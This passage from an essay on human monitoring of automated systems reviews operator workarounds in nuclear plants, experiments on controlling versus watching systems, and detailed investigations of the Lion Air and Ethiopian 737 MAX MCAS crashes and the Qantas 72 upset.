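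The crew noticed some of the deception. When they discussed the runs afterwards, before they learned the study's purpose, they said that something was wrong with the indicators in a few of them. They joked that one "could be a cyber-attack", and another reminded them of Three Mile Island. Adams and colleagues do not report how many false indicators the crew recognized, or how quickly.

It does give some idea of how the crew cross-checked the readings. They had taken an action, knew roughly how the plant should respond, and saw that some readings did not fit. An operator who knows the plant well enough to predict its response can make this check without a second instrument. People who only watch a process seldom get to make it. The crew would normally also have had a field operator to tell them what was happening elsewhere in the plant, and they suggested that an experimenter play that role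 in future.

The core may have stayed cool for reasons other than the operators noticing the false indicators. The simulator's automatic safety systems acted in some runs, and the operators said that their job was to follow the written procedures and leave diagnosis until the plant was stable. They had tried to diagnose the faults on the first day, when the indicators were accurate, but gave this up as unrealistic and were mostly following procedures by the time the false indicators appeared. Acting without a diagnosis in this way can be sensible, but the operators also said that alarms and key indicators were crucial to working out the problem. If an attacker falsified the readings that the crew must check under a procedure, following it carefully could lead them to the wrong step.

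*Command and Control*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, describes a leak in which a false reading misled the operators. A relief valve stuck open and sent reactor coolant into a tank. The tank's level gauge had read 52% before the leak, and a rising reading would have been a strong clue. But the incoming water raised the pressure from about 20 to more than 260 pounds per square inch, which pushed down the gauge's float, and the reading fell to −9%, or less than empty. The operators took about three hours to realize that the reactor was losing coolant, then needed less than ten minutes to do what would stop the leak. By then about 63,000 litres had escaped.

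A reading below empty is impossible, so it should have cast doubt on the gauge. But it did not show where the water was going, and intervening was easy compared with diagnosing the problem. NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions*, published in December 2025, gives guidance for reviewing whether a control room's displays help staff detect and manage failing instruments, so that they do not have to depend on spotting an impossible number.

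### Workarounds that fill gaps, and workarounds that hide them

An operator who moves an alarm limit to create a reminder also removes the warning at the original limit until somebody resets the alarm. Many informal techniques have similar drawbacks. They may breach a procedure that exists for a good reason, or keep a badly designed system running so smoothly that nobody fixes it.

Carvalho and colleagues saw both problems. On the night of the shutdown, the work schedule told the crew to begin instrument tests as soon as the reactor stopped, but the test procedure required them to wait until it had cooled, at least six hours later. The supervisor let the tests go ahead. Alarms then sounded constantly, and the crew broke the rules by reaching inside an equipment rack to silence them. Carvalho and colleagues defend this because the reactor was already shut down and the noise was distracting.

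But a reactor that has shut down still needs cooling, and the tests were also interfering with the system that removed the heat. The reactor operator said the crew could not tell whether the stoppages came from the tests or from a real problem. Silencing the alarm did not help them find out, but stopping the tests did more good. The supervisor stopped them at about 2 a.m., allowed another attempt at 4 and stopped them again at 5.15. He later said he should never have authorized the tests.

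The crew handled another problem that night more carefully. When they switched off two pumps, the pressure rose from 33 to 36 bar. An automatic interlock set at 34 bar then blocked one of the three circuits cooling the reactor. The operators considered opening a breaker to bypass the interlock, but instead lowered the pressure with a water spray, which brought the circuit back into use and left the interlock working. The outgoing foreman laughed and asked one of them, "You gonna cheat the big brother, aren't you?" That operator had seen the problem before and knew the trick.

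Roth's idea of finishing the design explains why operators do these things. The alarm system at the Brazilian plant could not distinguish a shutdown from normal running, and the schedule and the test procedure contradicted each other, so operators had to make choices the designers had not made. Carvalho and colleagues argue that these actions should not count as violations. In their view, breaking procedure threatens safety only when the people involved misunderstand the situation.

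That is a poor guide to what a crew should do at the time, because people who misunderstand a situation usually think they understand it. The operators at Three Mile Island thought they understood theirs when they cut back the emergency pumps. Carvalho and colleagues also describe only a handful of incidents, none of which ended in an accident, so their cases cannot show how often similar improvisations go wrong. It is more useful to distinguish workarounds that add information from those that remove a protection. A note on a panel or a call to a field operator does little harm if the suspicion behind it is mistaken, whereas bypassing an interlock could do a great deal.

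Even the water spray had a hidden drawback. The same blockage had happened before, and operators had told one another how to clear it, but had not told the people who could have prevented it. The limit may have been too tight, the pressure sensors inaccurate, or the interlock unnecessary at that stage of a shutdown. The plant's engineers, its supplier or the regulator could have found out, but only if the operators had told them about the problem.

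In a simulator session, an instructor told a crew to check a graph of pressure and temperature before reducing the pressure to 80 bar, although the written procedure required them to reduce it unconditionally. The crew saw his point at once but replied, in coarser language, that they would be in serious trouble if they did not follow the procedure. Carvalho and colleagues think that fear of such trouble keeps operators from discussing their shortcuts openly. Managers who want to hear about a badly chosen limit will have to let operators admit how they get around it.

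## Experiments comparing people who control a system with people who watch it

Acting on the system seemed to help the two operators in the Idaho simulator notice that something was wrong. If this is true of people in general, they should notice a change sooner when they control a system than when a machine controls it. Researchers have tested this since the 1960s, mostly with joysticks and flight simulators, and their results conflict.

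### Steering a cursor

In the usual task, a person uses a joystick to keep a cursor on a target that wanders around a small screen while random disturbances push the cursor about. Without warning, the cursor starts to respond differently to the joystick, and the person pulls a trigger when they notice the change. In a second version, an autopilot steers the cursor and the person only watches.

Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload on the Detection*, gave this task to five student pilots at the University of Illinois. The stick controlled a mixture of the cursor's speed and its acceleration. If a person pushes the stick a distance *u* and holds it there for *t* seconds, the cursor's speed from a standstill is, apart from a constant factor,

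speed = (1 − *a*) · *u* + *a* · *u* · *t*

Normally *a* was 0.3, and at each failure the computer changed it to 0.9. The cursor then starts at 0.1*u* instead of 0.7*u*, so it seems sluggish. After one second its speed is the same as it would be with the normal setting, and after three seconds it is moving at 2.8*u* instead of 1.6*u*. Anyone who steers as before will overshoot the target.

Each run lasted 150 seconds and contained four to six failures. If the student missed a failure, the system began to return to normal after six seconds. Wickens and Kessel adjusted the autopilot so that it followed the target about as accurately as each student did by hand.

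The researchers saw reasons why either controllers or watchers might be better at detecting a change in the system. Controllers know what they told the system to do, and can sense a change in their own movements through *proprioception*, the sense of where one's body is and how it is moving. But they have more work to do than watchers, and by adapting to the change, they may remove the error on the screen that would have revealed it.

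The students reacted considerably faster when they were steering, but they missed more failures. With no other task to do, they caught on average about 48% of failures when steering and 69% when watching. All five caught more when watching. They gave false alarms in about 12% of the six-second intervals without a failure when steering, and 14% when watching. The *d* in the earlier arithmetic was therefore lower for controllers, although a real controller who notices a fault sooner also has more time to act on it.

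Controllers made many of their detections in the first second or two, and later detections came more slowly. Their stick movements also became faster after the failure. Wickens and Kessel concluded that controllers felt themselves steering differently, and that this clue soon faded. The size of the error on the screen correlated at 0.31 with how quickly controllers reacted, and adding stick speed raised the correlation to 0.47. That fits their explanation, but a controller who already suspected a change might also have moved the stick faster.

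### Practice at steering helps people watch

In the first experiment the same students both steered and watched, so what they learned from steering could have helped them when they watched. Kessel and Wickens therefore used separate groups, 18 people in all, in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems* (1982). This time the controllers were both faster and more accurate than the watchers.

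*The Internal Model*, an earlier report by Kessel and Wickens, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. One group steered for three days and then watched for three, a second did the reverse, and a third watched throughout. On a score combining speed and accuracy, the controllers' advantage was about five times as large as in the first experiment. The watchers did about as well as before, so the advantage grew because the controllers did better. Kessel and Wickens suggested that students who alternated between the two tasks had relied too much on what they saw and neglected what they felt. With only about six people in each group, differences in ability could also have contributed.

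Students who had steered first were better at watching than students who had never steered. General familiarity with the laboratory does not explain this, because the group that watched throughout did no better in its second three days. Practice at watching helped students much less with steering. It seemed to give them an advantage on the first day of testing, but this disappeared by the second.

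Bainbridge had argued that people learn how a plant behaves mostly by acting on it, and this experiment is good evidence for that view. Once the students became watchers, they felt nothing through the stick, so they must have been using something they had learned earlier. But they switched from steering to watching within a week, so the experiment did not test how much of the benefit would last through years of watching, which is the worry about pilots who rarely fly by hand.

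### Pilots who did better as watchers

However, Ephrath and Curry (1977), in *Detection by pilots of system failures during instrument landings*, found that pilots in a simulator noticed a failure significantly faster when the autopilot controlled the affected axis than when they controlled it themselves. The pilots' workload was lowest when they only monitored the approach and highest when they were flying.

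*Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on detecting failures, describes an experiment in which fifteen professional pilots landed with no outside view in three levels of wind. The autopilot controlled both the aircraft's sideways path and its descent, only one of them, or neither. Some approaches had a failure in one of these two axes and others had none. Pilots sometimes missed a failure in an axis they were flying by hand, but never missed one in an axis the autopilot was flying.

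Workload may explain part of the conflict, but probably not all of it. Landing an airliner blind takes far more attention than following a cursor. But Ephrath and Curry separated the effects of workload and of who was flying, and found that who was flying mattered more. Wickens and Kessel also gave their students a second task, keeping an unstable marker centred with the other hand. This made detection worse in general, but controllers were still faster.

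The type of failure probably matters more. In the cursor task, people had to change how they steered. In Ephrath's landing experiments, as Wickens and Kessel pointed out, the failure gradually pushed the aircraft off its path. A pilot who is flying can correct such a drift without changing technique, and may do so without noticing. These corrections keep the instruments looking normal. The autopilot did not adapt to the failure, so a pilot who was watching could probably see the drift more clearly.

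Real autopilots often compensate for a fault. In February 1985, an engine on a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power at 41,000 feet over the Pacific. The autopilot counteracted the resulting roll, which hid from the crew how close they were to losing control. When the captain switched it off, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew recovered. If Ephrath and Curry had used an autopilot that hid failures in this way, the watchers might well have lost their advantage.

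Some failures are also much harder for watchers to notice than others. Gawron describes a 1968 simulator study by Vreuls and colleagues in which the autopilot sometimes stopped working without moving the controls and sometimes steered slowly off course. Pilots missed 39 of 216 failures of the first kind, which gave them nothing to see until the aircraft began to wander, but only 5 of 216 of the second.

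Researchers proposed rules to reconcile these results. *The Structure of Processing Resource Demands in Monitoring Automatic Systems* (Micalizzi, 1981) reports a model by Curry and Ephrath that predicts watchers will detect failures faster than controllers when steering takes a lot of attention or when controllers adapt slowly. Rouse, whom Gawron quotes, suggested that controlling helps if it provides clues to the failure and leaves the person enough attention to use them. This is plausible, but Rouse was explaining existing results, so the idea needs tests in which researchers specify beforehand which clues each person will have.

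### Working the problem out

Steering gives people bodily feedback and keeps them busy with the task, and either could explain any advantage they have over people who only watch. Tasks without a control stick can show whether active participation helps by itself.

Gawron describes one such experiment, by Kerstholt and Passenier, in which 30 maritime students dealt with disturbances in a ship's systems. An interactive computer aid required students to enter values for the affected systems, while an automatic one made the diagnosis for them. Both gave the same advice, yet students took more incorrect actions with the automatic aid. After the experimenters removed the aids, students who had used the interactive one approached problems in a more structured way. The interactive aid had given them no extra physical sensation of the ship's systems, so the benefit probably came from working through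 the problem.

Endsley and Kiris reached a similar conclusion in 1995 with a navigation task. An expert system, a program that gives advice based on stored knowledge, helped people make decisions and then failed. People who had left more of the work to the program took longer to decide for themselves and understood the situation less well. Endsley and Kiris thought the main reason was that these people had been passively receiving answers instead of working the problem out.

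*Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision* (Somon, Campagne and colleagues, 2022) cites this experiment as evidence for the out-of-the-loop problem. It lists possible parts of that problem, including lower vigilance, poorer awareness of the situation and weaker motor ability. A slow response after a failure does not by itself show which of these caused it.

The 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues also suggests that more automation is most likely to worsen performance after a failure when it goes beyond helping people analyse information and starts choosing actions for them. A display that shows a trend may therefore do less harm than one that also gives the operator instructions.

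Ephrath and Curry's result is consistent with this because they measured how well pilots noticed a failure, whereas the meta-analysis is about how well people perform after one. Someone watching may notice a drift early but still control the aircraft badly after taking over, because noticing a problem and correcting it require different skills.

### What the hands add

Kessel and Wickens tested their explanation by changing the joystick. According to Gawron, they compared a stick that moved freely with one that resisted movement with a force of 520 grams. They expected people to notice failures less well with the free stick, but found no decline. Pressure against the hand was therefore not the crucial clue. But people could still sense how far and how fast their hands were moving, so the experiment did not rule out proprioception.

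In a 1980 experiment, which Gawron also describes, Wickens and Kessel found that mental arithmetic made watchers worse at noticing failures, and a second steering task made controllers worse. Neither task had this effect on the other group. This suggests that controllers relied partly on their own movements to notice failures. But in the 1977 experiment, a second steering task had made watchers worse too, so the evidence is mixed.

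A more recent experiment comes closer to separating the effect of feeling the controls move from the effect of operating them. In *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, Van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues (2025) tested 20 professional pilots in a moving simulator of a small twin-engine propeller aircraft. The control column moved when the autopilot steered, as it does in most current aircraft but often not in newer ones with electronic controls.

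In one scenario an engine lost its power over a minute. In the other, ice buildup made the elevator, which controls the aircraft's pitch, less effective, so the nose tended to rise. Each pilot experienced each fault once while flying by hand and once with the autopilot on.

Pilots took about 20 seconds to notice the engine failure, whether they flew by hand or on autopilot. On autopilot, 13 of the 20 first noticed an engine gauge falling. When they flew by hand, 13 first noticed the aircraft rolling and turning, or their need to correct it. No instrument showed the ice directly, and pilots noticed it after an average of 70 seconds by hand and 78 seconds on autopilot, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

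While the autopilot flew through the ice, pilots could choose whether to keep their hands on the column, which was slowly moving forward. Only two of the 13 who kept their hands on it did not notice the problem until a stall began, when the wings start to lose lift, compared with six of the seven who kept their hands off. Pilots with their hands on the column noticed the ice 23 seconds earlier on average, a significant difference.

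These pilots' advantage most likely came from feeling the column move. They were not steering, so it did not come from being busy with the controls. But pilots who choose to keep their hands on the column may also be generally more alert. Researchers could separate these two explanations by randomly assigning pilots to hold the column or leave it alone.

Touch added little in the engine failure scenario. Thirteen pilots also had their hands on the column as the autopilot turned it to counter the roll, but none named its movement as the first clue. The engine gauge had started to fall immediately. Touch was more useful in the ice scenario because the pilots had no gauge for ice.

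Flying by hand did not guarantee that pilots would notice the ice. Two noticed it only when the aircraft began to stall, apparently because they had been correcting for it without realizing. Others deliberately stopped correcting and let the column go slack to see what the aircraft would do. A pilot using the autopilot would have to take over to do the same.

Most pilots who noticed the effects of the ice did not identify the cause. Only six suggested ice, and others blamed a jammed elevator, a fault in the trim or a shift in the cargo, but all of them diagnosed the engine failure correctly. The paper-makers at Frogmore said they could often tell the cause of a fault by sound or touch, but they had spent years with their machines. These pilots were in a generic cockpit unlike the ones they used at work, and the Illinois students had practised for only a few days.

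The experiments therefore give some support to one part of embodied knowledge, feeling that something has changed before an instrument shows it. They did not test whether people learn what that feeling means by working with one machine for years.

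## Lion Air and the Boeing 737 MAX: one fault, two crews, two outcomes

In October 2018, two Lion Air crews flew the same Boeing 737 MAX 8 on consecutive flights with the same faulty sensor. Like most of the pilots who noticed the ice in the simulator, they had difficulty identifying what was wrong. The crew of flight JT043 got the problem under control and landed safely, but the crew of JT610 lost control the next morning, and all 189 people on board died. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report of Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes both flights in enough detail to compare them step by step.

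### A single sensor and a system missing from the manuals

The *angle of attack* is the angle at which a wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle gets too large, the wing stalls. The 737 MAX measures it with two small vanes, one on each side of the nose, which turn to line up with the airflow. Computers use the readings to trigger the stall warning and to correct the airspeed and altitude displays, so one bad vane can set off several alarms that seem unrelated.

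Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the MAX because it found that the aircraft's engines, which were larger than those on earlier 737s, would probably spoil its handling at high angles of attack. When the angle was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the *stabilizer*, the small horizontal wing at the tail. It worked only with the autopilot off and the flaps retracted, and it relied on one angle-of-attack vane at a time. Pilots could stop it with the electric *trim* switches on the control wheel, which tilt the stabilizer so that pilots don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the column. But if the vane's reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS started again.

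Boeing had first limited each activation to 0.6° of stabilizer movement, then raised the limit to 2.5° after flight tests at low speed. The stabilizer can move only 4.2° in the nose-down direction, so two full activations without correction would move it to its limit. At the normal rate of 0.27° a second, one full activation took a little over nine seconds.

MCAS was also an exception to a rule that pilots could have learned by feel. On other 737s, pulling back on the column stops the electric trim from pushing the nose down. Boeing had to disable this feature while MCAS was acting, because it would have stopped MCAS from pushing the nose down.

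The pilots knew none of this. In March 2016 Boeing proposed to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) leaving MCAS out of the crew manual and the list of differences from earlier 737s. Boeing argued that MCAS ran automatically in the background, that crews would not encounter it in normal flying, and that if it malfunctioned they could use the existing checklist for a *runaway stabilizer*, one that moves without a command. The FAA agreed. According to KNKT, Boeing and the FAA did not consider in these discussions that a false reading could trigger MCAS repeatedly. Boeing also had little reason to draw attention to MCAS, because one of its purposes was to make the MAX handle so much like its predecessor that pilots would need no simulator training.

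The crews also had no warning that the two angle-of-attack vanes disagreed. Boeing intended every MAX to display a message when the vanes differed by at least 10° for ten seconds, but because of a software error, the message appeared only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack gauge. About 20% of airlines had chosen the gauge, but Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety and scheduled the correction for 2020.

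### From Denpasar to Jakarta

The aircraft's speed and altitude displays had been failing for several days when an engineer in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left vane on 28 October. The replacement read about 21° too high, most likely because a repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated it. An installation test should have revealed this, but the engineer did not record the readings, and KNKT could not establish whether anyone had performed the test properly.

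Before JT043 left that evening, the engineer told the captain about the new vane, and the captain mentioned it in his briefing. A third pilot, a first officer qualified on the MAX, was travelling in the cockpit's spare seat.

The *stick shaker*, which vibrates the control columns to warn of a stall, started just after take-off and continued for the whole flight, about 96 minutes. A message also warned that the two airspeed displays disagreed. The captain kept the nose at 15° and left the engines at take-off thrust. He compared his display with the first officer's and with the standby instrument, which has its own pressure probes, concluded that his own was wrong, and had the first officer fly. KNKT thought that knowing about the aircraft's earlier faults and new vane may have helped him. He had acquired this local knowledge of the aircraft only that evening.

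When the captain looked down to get the checklist handbook, the third pilot warned him that the aircraft was diving. The first officer said that the control column felt heavy, and the captain told him to trim. A few seconds after the first officer released the trim switches, the stabilizer moved nose-down again. After this happened three times, the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold. The captain recognized that the stabilizer was moving by itself and used the two cutout switches, which disconnect its electric motor. By then MCAS had activated 12 times, and the crew had taken three minutes and 40 seconds to find the solution.

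A few minutes later the captain turned the motor back on. The nose-down trim returned almost immediately, so he switched the motor off again, and the crew adjusted the stabilizer with a hand wheel for the rest of the flight. This test showed that switching off the motor stopped the nose-down trim, but it did not reveal the cause. His later report blamed the difference between the speed displays, when the faulty vane had caused both that difference and the stabilizer's movements.

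The captain then flew on to Jakarta. The weather was good and the aircraft was controllable. He had completed three checklists, none of which told him to land at the nearest suitable airport. He had handled the emergency well, but he seems to have taken the lack of an instruction to land as permission to continue. Boeing had records of 27 cases since 2001 in which the stick shaker went off on a 737. Eighteen of those crews turned back, three diverted, five continued, including this one, and the outcome of one flight is unknown. KNKT called the decision to continue highly unusual given the runaway stabilizer, and said that the aircraft was not fit to go on.

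### Who made the diagnosis?

Five months later, Levin and Suhartono (2019) reported in *Pilot who hitched a ride saved doomed Lion Air's 737...* that the third pilot had diagnosed the problem and told the crew to cut power to the motor. They cited two unnamed people familiar with the investigation. The next day, Swaragita (2019) reported in *KNKT confirms presence of third pilot who saved earlier Lion Air flight* that the investigators had confirmed the pilot's presence and conducted an interview with the pilot, but would not describe the pilot's actions.

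The final report gives the third pilot a smaller role and credits the captain with recognizing the runaway stabilizer and deciding to use the switches. The third pilot noticed the dive, raised the possibility of returning to Denpasar, and later watched the flight path, listened to the radio, checked that the crew skipped no checklist items, and calculated settings for the landing.

The press and the investigators agree that the third pilot was there and helped, but disagree about who made the diagnosis. The final report is the better source, since KNKT had the flight data and had interviewed the third pilot. But flight data cannot show who spoke first, and KNKT's head said that the voice recorder recovered after the crash held nothing from JT043. The third pilot may have suggested using the switches without the report mentioning it.

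Even on the investigators' account, the third pilot helped the crew notice the dive. The captain was looking for a handbook and the first officer was struggling with the control column, so the third pilot, who had nothing to operate, pointed it out. An ordinary crew of two would have had to notice the dive while doing those other tasks.

### What the crew wrote down

After landing, the captain told the engineer in Jakarta about the problems and wrote three of them in the aircraft's maintenance log: disagreeing airspeed readings, disagreeing altitude readings, and a warning light for the system that controls how heavy the column feels. He left out the stick shaker because he thought the other faults had caused it. He also left out the runaway stabilizer and his use of the cutout switches. The switches were back in their normal position after landing, so the engineer could not tell from them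 that they had been used.

To fix the faults in the log, the engineer flushed the lines that carry air pressure to the instruments and cleaned an electrical connector. The aircraft then passed its tests, and the engineer released it at 2.30 in the morning. The troubleshooting procedures for those faults did not include checking the vane's readings. KNKT concluded that the procedure for the missing warning message, which did include that check, would have exposed the bad vane.

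The captain gave a better clue in a separate electronic report to the airline's safety department. He wrote that the speed trim system was "running to the wrong direction", and MCAS was part of that system. The department did not process reports outside office hours and acknowledged this one at about 8.30 a.m., two hours after JT610 had crashed. The captain also sent the information to the manager on duty, who was in Saudi Arabia and took it for an everyday technical problem.

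The JT043 crew had learned that the stabilizer would push the nose down repeatedly and that two switches would stop it. Nobody passed either fact to the next crew. A complete log entry might not have saved them, since the voice recorder captured no discussion of the aircraft's previous faults while they prepared for the flight. A full entry might have helped more by leading the engineer to ground the aircraft.

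### From Jakarta into the sea

JT610 took off at about 6.20 a.m. with no third pilot. The captain, who was flying, had told his first officer that he had flu. The first officer had received a call at four that morning about a change to his schedule. The stick shaker started as the nose wheel left the runway, and the same airspeed warning followed. The first officer asked whether the captain wanted to return, but got no answer.

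This captain also had the false display, but he kept flying the aircraft himself for most of the flight. He tried to hand over control after about a minute and a half, but the first officer told him to stand by. The first officer asked the air traffic controller for the aircraft's altitude, apparently to get independent evidence, but the controller's radar receives altitude from the aircraft itself, so the answer could not show which display was right.

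When the crew retracted the flaps, about two minutes into the flight, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The captain ordered the flaps out again. MCAS works only with the flaps in, so extending them kept it inactive for more than two and a half minutes. The crew had found a remedy, but nothing on the voice recording suggests that they knew it. They then retracted the flaps again without any recorded discussion, and MCAS resumed.

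For the next five minutes the captain did what the JT043 crew had done before they used the cutout switches. Each time MCAS pushed the nose down, he trimmed it back up. KNKT's timeline lists 21 MCAS activations while he was flying. He had to hold his trim switches for longer than MCAS had run, because they moved the stabilizer more slowly. Once, MCAS took the trim from 6.19 to 4.67 units in six seconds, and the captain needed eight seconds to bring it back to 6.27. If a pilot trimmed for only as long as MCAS did, the trim would end up further nose-down after each activation.

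Meanwhile the first officer was busy with a checklist. The captain had asked for the unreliable airspeed steps, which pilots are supposed to know by heart. The first officer did not perform them, and he took three minutes and 40 seconds to find the page, as long as the JT043 crew had needed to solve the whole problem. The checklist would probably not have helped much. The crew was supposed to compare airspeeds once the aircraft was in trim and steady, which it never was. They were also supposed to distrust any reading more than 20 knots from the value in a table, but the two displays differed by only about 15 knots.

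Radio communication added to the JT610 crew's workload. The JT043 captain had declared an urgent situation and asked to keep flying straight ahead. The JT610 crew reported a "flight control problem" but did not declare an emergency. The controller's procedures did not treat such a problem as an emergency, and the controller gave the crew eight heading changes. The JT610 captain also sent for an engineer who was travelling as a passenger, and was heard asking someone to look at what had happened. He may have wanted the kind of help the third pilot gave the JT043 captain, but the engineer was not qualified on the MAX.

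About ten minutes into the flight, the captain asked the first officer to take over. He did not mention that the nose kept dropping or that he had been trimming it back up every few seconds, and Lion Air's procedures did not require him to. The operators Bainbridge described came in early to get a feel for the process before taking over. The first officer had spent the preceding minutes reading and had to learn how the aircraft was behaving while flying it.

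MCAS activated five more times, for about 24 seconds in total. After taking control, the first officer trimmed against it for about ten seconds. The trim fell from 5.4 units to 0.3. The force on his column rose to 103 pounds, well above the 75 that regulations allow for a short two-handed pull, and the aircraft still descended. He said the aircraft was flying down, and the captain, who was talking to the controller, replied that it was okay. The recording ended one minute after the first officer confirmed that he had control.

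### Three seconds

Boeing's safety analysis assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that pilots would begin to respond within three seconds. Both crews did pull back on the column in about that time. The three minutes and 40 seconds that the JT043 crew took is not comparable with Boeing's figure, because it includes the time they needed to work out what was wrong.

Boeing wrongly assumed that pilots would not need to diagnose the fault. It expected them to pull back and then trim away all the remaining force on the column, whatever the cause, and it regarded the cutout switches as available but not required. Its engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed that the crew would trim fully each time. The crews on both flights trimmed inconsistently. They were reacting to a heavy column and did not know that a system was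 about to push the nose down again.

Boeing also expected pilots to recognize the problem from the trim wheels in the cockpit, which spin when the stabilizer moves. KNKT noted that the stick shaker may have drowned out their sound. The movement also differed from a typical runaway, which is continuous, because MCAS kept stopping. Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the stabilizer movement without the false vane reading that would cause it, so the test pilots did not have to identify the fault among the other alarms.

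Based on these assumptions, Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", which meant that it could happen up to once in 100,000 flight hours and the rules did not require a second sensor. The limit for a "hazardous" failure was once in ten million hours. KNKT estimated that a vane fails about once in a million hours, which is acceptable for a major failure but not a hazardous one. That estimate is weak because it rests on a single failure in the young MAX fleet. Boeing's longer record for the 737, 25 stick-shaker activations in 240 million hours, suggests about one failure in ten million hours, which would put a single vane close to the hazardous limit. At either rate, relying on one vane would have been much harder to justify if the analysis had expected less of the pilots. The danger was not entirely new, since false angle-of-attack data had also made a Qantas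 Airbus pitch down in 2008.

In terms of the earlier arithmetic, Boeing's analysis in effect set *d*, the share of errors that people catch, to 1. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the pilots in both MAX crashes had not responded as the analysis assumed, and that FAA guidance gave no clear direction on how to allow for several alarms at once. The NTSB made seven recommendations and called for better ways to check such assumptions.

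### Ethiopian 302

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin reminding pilots how to disable the system. On 10 March 2019, less than five months after the crash, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa for Nairobi in another MAX 8. Shortly after take-off, the left vane's reading jumped to 74.5° while the right showed 15.3°. The stick shaker started. After the autopilot disconnected, the automatic trim commanded nose-down four times.

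According to the preliminary findings that KNKT summarizes, the crew countered with electric trim, then carried out the runaway-stabilizer checklist and used the cutout switches. They had reached the same diagnosis as the JT043 captain, but trimming by hand did not work. They lost control, and all 157 people on board died.

The switches prevent further movement but leave the stabilizer where it is. A pilot then has to bring it back by turning the trim wheel by hand, which can be too difficult in a fast, badly trimmed aircraft because the air presses so hard on the tail. The JT043 crew could still trim by hand after using the switches. The Ethiopian 302 crew detected and diagnosed the problem, but by then the checklist's remedy was no longer enough.

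### Pilots or design?

Some experts put much of the blame on the pilots. Jeffrey Guzzetti, a former head of accident investigation at the FAA, told Levin and Suhartono that it was "simply implausible" for the MCAS fault alone to bring down a modern airliner with a trained crew. The Lion Air evidence gives this view some support. Training records show that the JT610 first officer had trouble handling the aircraft and identifying checklists, and both problems recurred on the flight. His captain had kept the aircraft under control against the same fault. Startle and fading hand-flying skill may also have contributed, as they have in other accidents.

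The argument over Ethiopian 302 was sharper. The Ethiopian investigators named MCAS alone as the probable cause, according to Flightradar24, and their head, Amdeye Ayalew, blamed Boeing for not disclosing problems with it early enough (Africanews, 2022). The American and French investigators took the unusual step of publishing their own comments. NTSB (2022) objected that the Ethiopians had left its comments out of the final report and had paid too little attention to human performance. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reported that some people involved in the investigation thought the pilots' performance had mattered even more than the design.

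The critics are right that an investigation should examine what the crew did, because otherwise it cannot explain why a crew with the right checklist still crashed. But the crew's actions do not excuse the design. The regulations required that pilots be able to counter a failure without exceptional skill, so the design should be judged by how an average crew would respond on a bad day. The JT610 pilots had passed their checks and held valid licences. An airline with thousands of pilots will always have some who are tired, ill or slow to find a checklist.

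The JT043 crew stopped MCAS without ever having heard of it. But they had a third pilot and knew about the new vane, and MCAS still activated 12 times before they worked out how to stop it. Three flights are far too few to estimate how often other crews would have succeeded, but they do show that Boeing should not have counted on every crew succeeding.

Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months while Boeing changed it. The redesigned MCAS compares both vanes and stays off if they disagree. It activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and pilots can now counter it with the column alone. Boeing also fixed the missing warning message, and pilots now learn about MCAS and practise handling its failure in a simulator. Crews still have the cutout switches, but they should no longer need them because of a single bad vane.

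## Qantas 72 and the record of flights saved by their crews

The Qantas Airbus that pitched down on 7 October 2008 had better protection against a bad sensor than the 737 MAX. Three separate data units measured its angle of attack, and its flight computers compared the results. Flight QF72 was carrying 303 passengers and 12 crew from Singapore to Perth when one unit began sending false values and the comparison failed to screen them out. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, reconstructs what happened almost second by second.

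The computers on this aircraft, an A330, normally used the average angle of attack from the first two units. If either of those differed sharply from the other values, the computers used a stored value for the next 1.2 seconds. This handled a single false spike. But the faulty unit sent many spikes, and when two came 1.2 seconds apart, the second could arrive just as the stored value expired, and the computers would treat it as genuine. They then pushed the nose down as if the aircraft were close to a stall.

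Airbus's design reviews, safety assessment and simulations in 1991 and 1992 did not reveal this flaw. The spikes probably arose because the unit labelled the value of one quantity as another, so that it could send out an altitude as an angle, for example. The investigators never established what triggered this.

### What the crew could do

The fault began at about 12.40 p.m. local time, while the aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet. Two seconds later the autopilot disconnected and the captain took control. The first officer had left for a rest break about a minute and a half earlier, so the second officer, a relief pilot, was in the right-hand seat.

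Stall and overspeed warnings sounded, indicating that the aircraft was flying both too slowly and too fast. The airspeed and altitude on the captain's display were fluctuating, but the other pilot's display and the standby instruments were steady, and nothing else suggested that the aircraft was near either limit. The captain therefore flew by the steady instruments. This independent evidence helped him avoid a commission error, such as responding to the stall warning by lowering the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally.

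None of the messages so far indicated a problem with the flight controls. The captain was still uneasy about the information he was getting and asked the second officer to call the first officer back. The second officer was on the phone to the cabin when the nose dropped, two minutes after the fault began.

The false command lasted less than two seconds. The captain correctly pulled back on his sidestick at once, but an A330's sidestick has no mechanical link to the elevators. It sends signals to the flight computers, which did not respond to his input for about two seconds, so he could not stop the first command from taking effect. The aircraft lost about 150 feet in that time and 690 feet in all, and its nose reached 8.4° below the horizon. The drop threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling.

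Sixteen seconds after the first pitch-down began, while the captain was still recovering from it, the second officer told everyone to sit down and fasten their seat belts. At least 60 passengers had been sitting with their belts undone. A second, milder pitch-down followed two minutes and 41 seconds after the first. The aircraft lost 400 feet, and again the controls did not respond for at least two seconds. The announcement may have prevented more injuries than anything the pilots could have done with the controls, but at least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured on the flight, 12 of them seriously.

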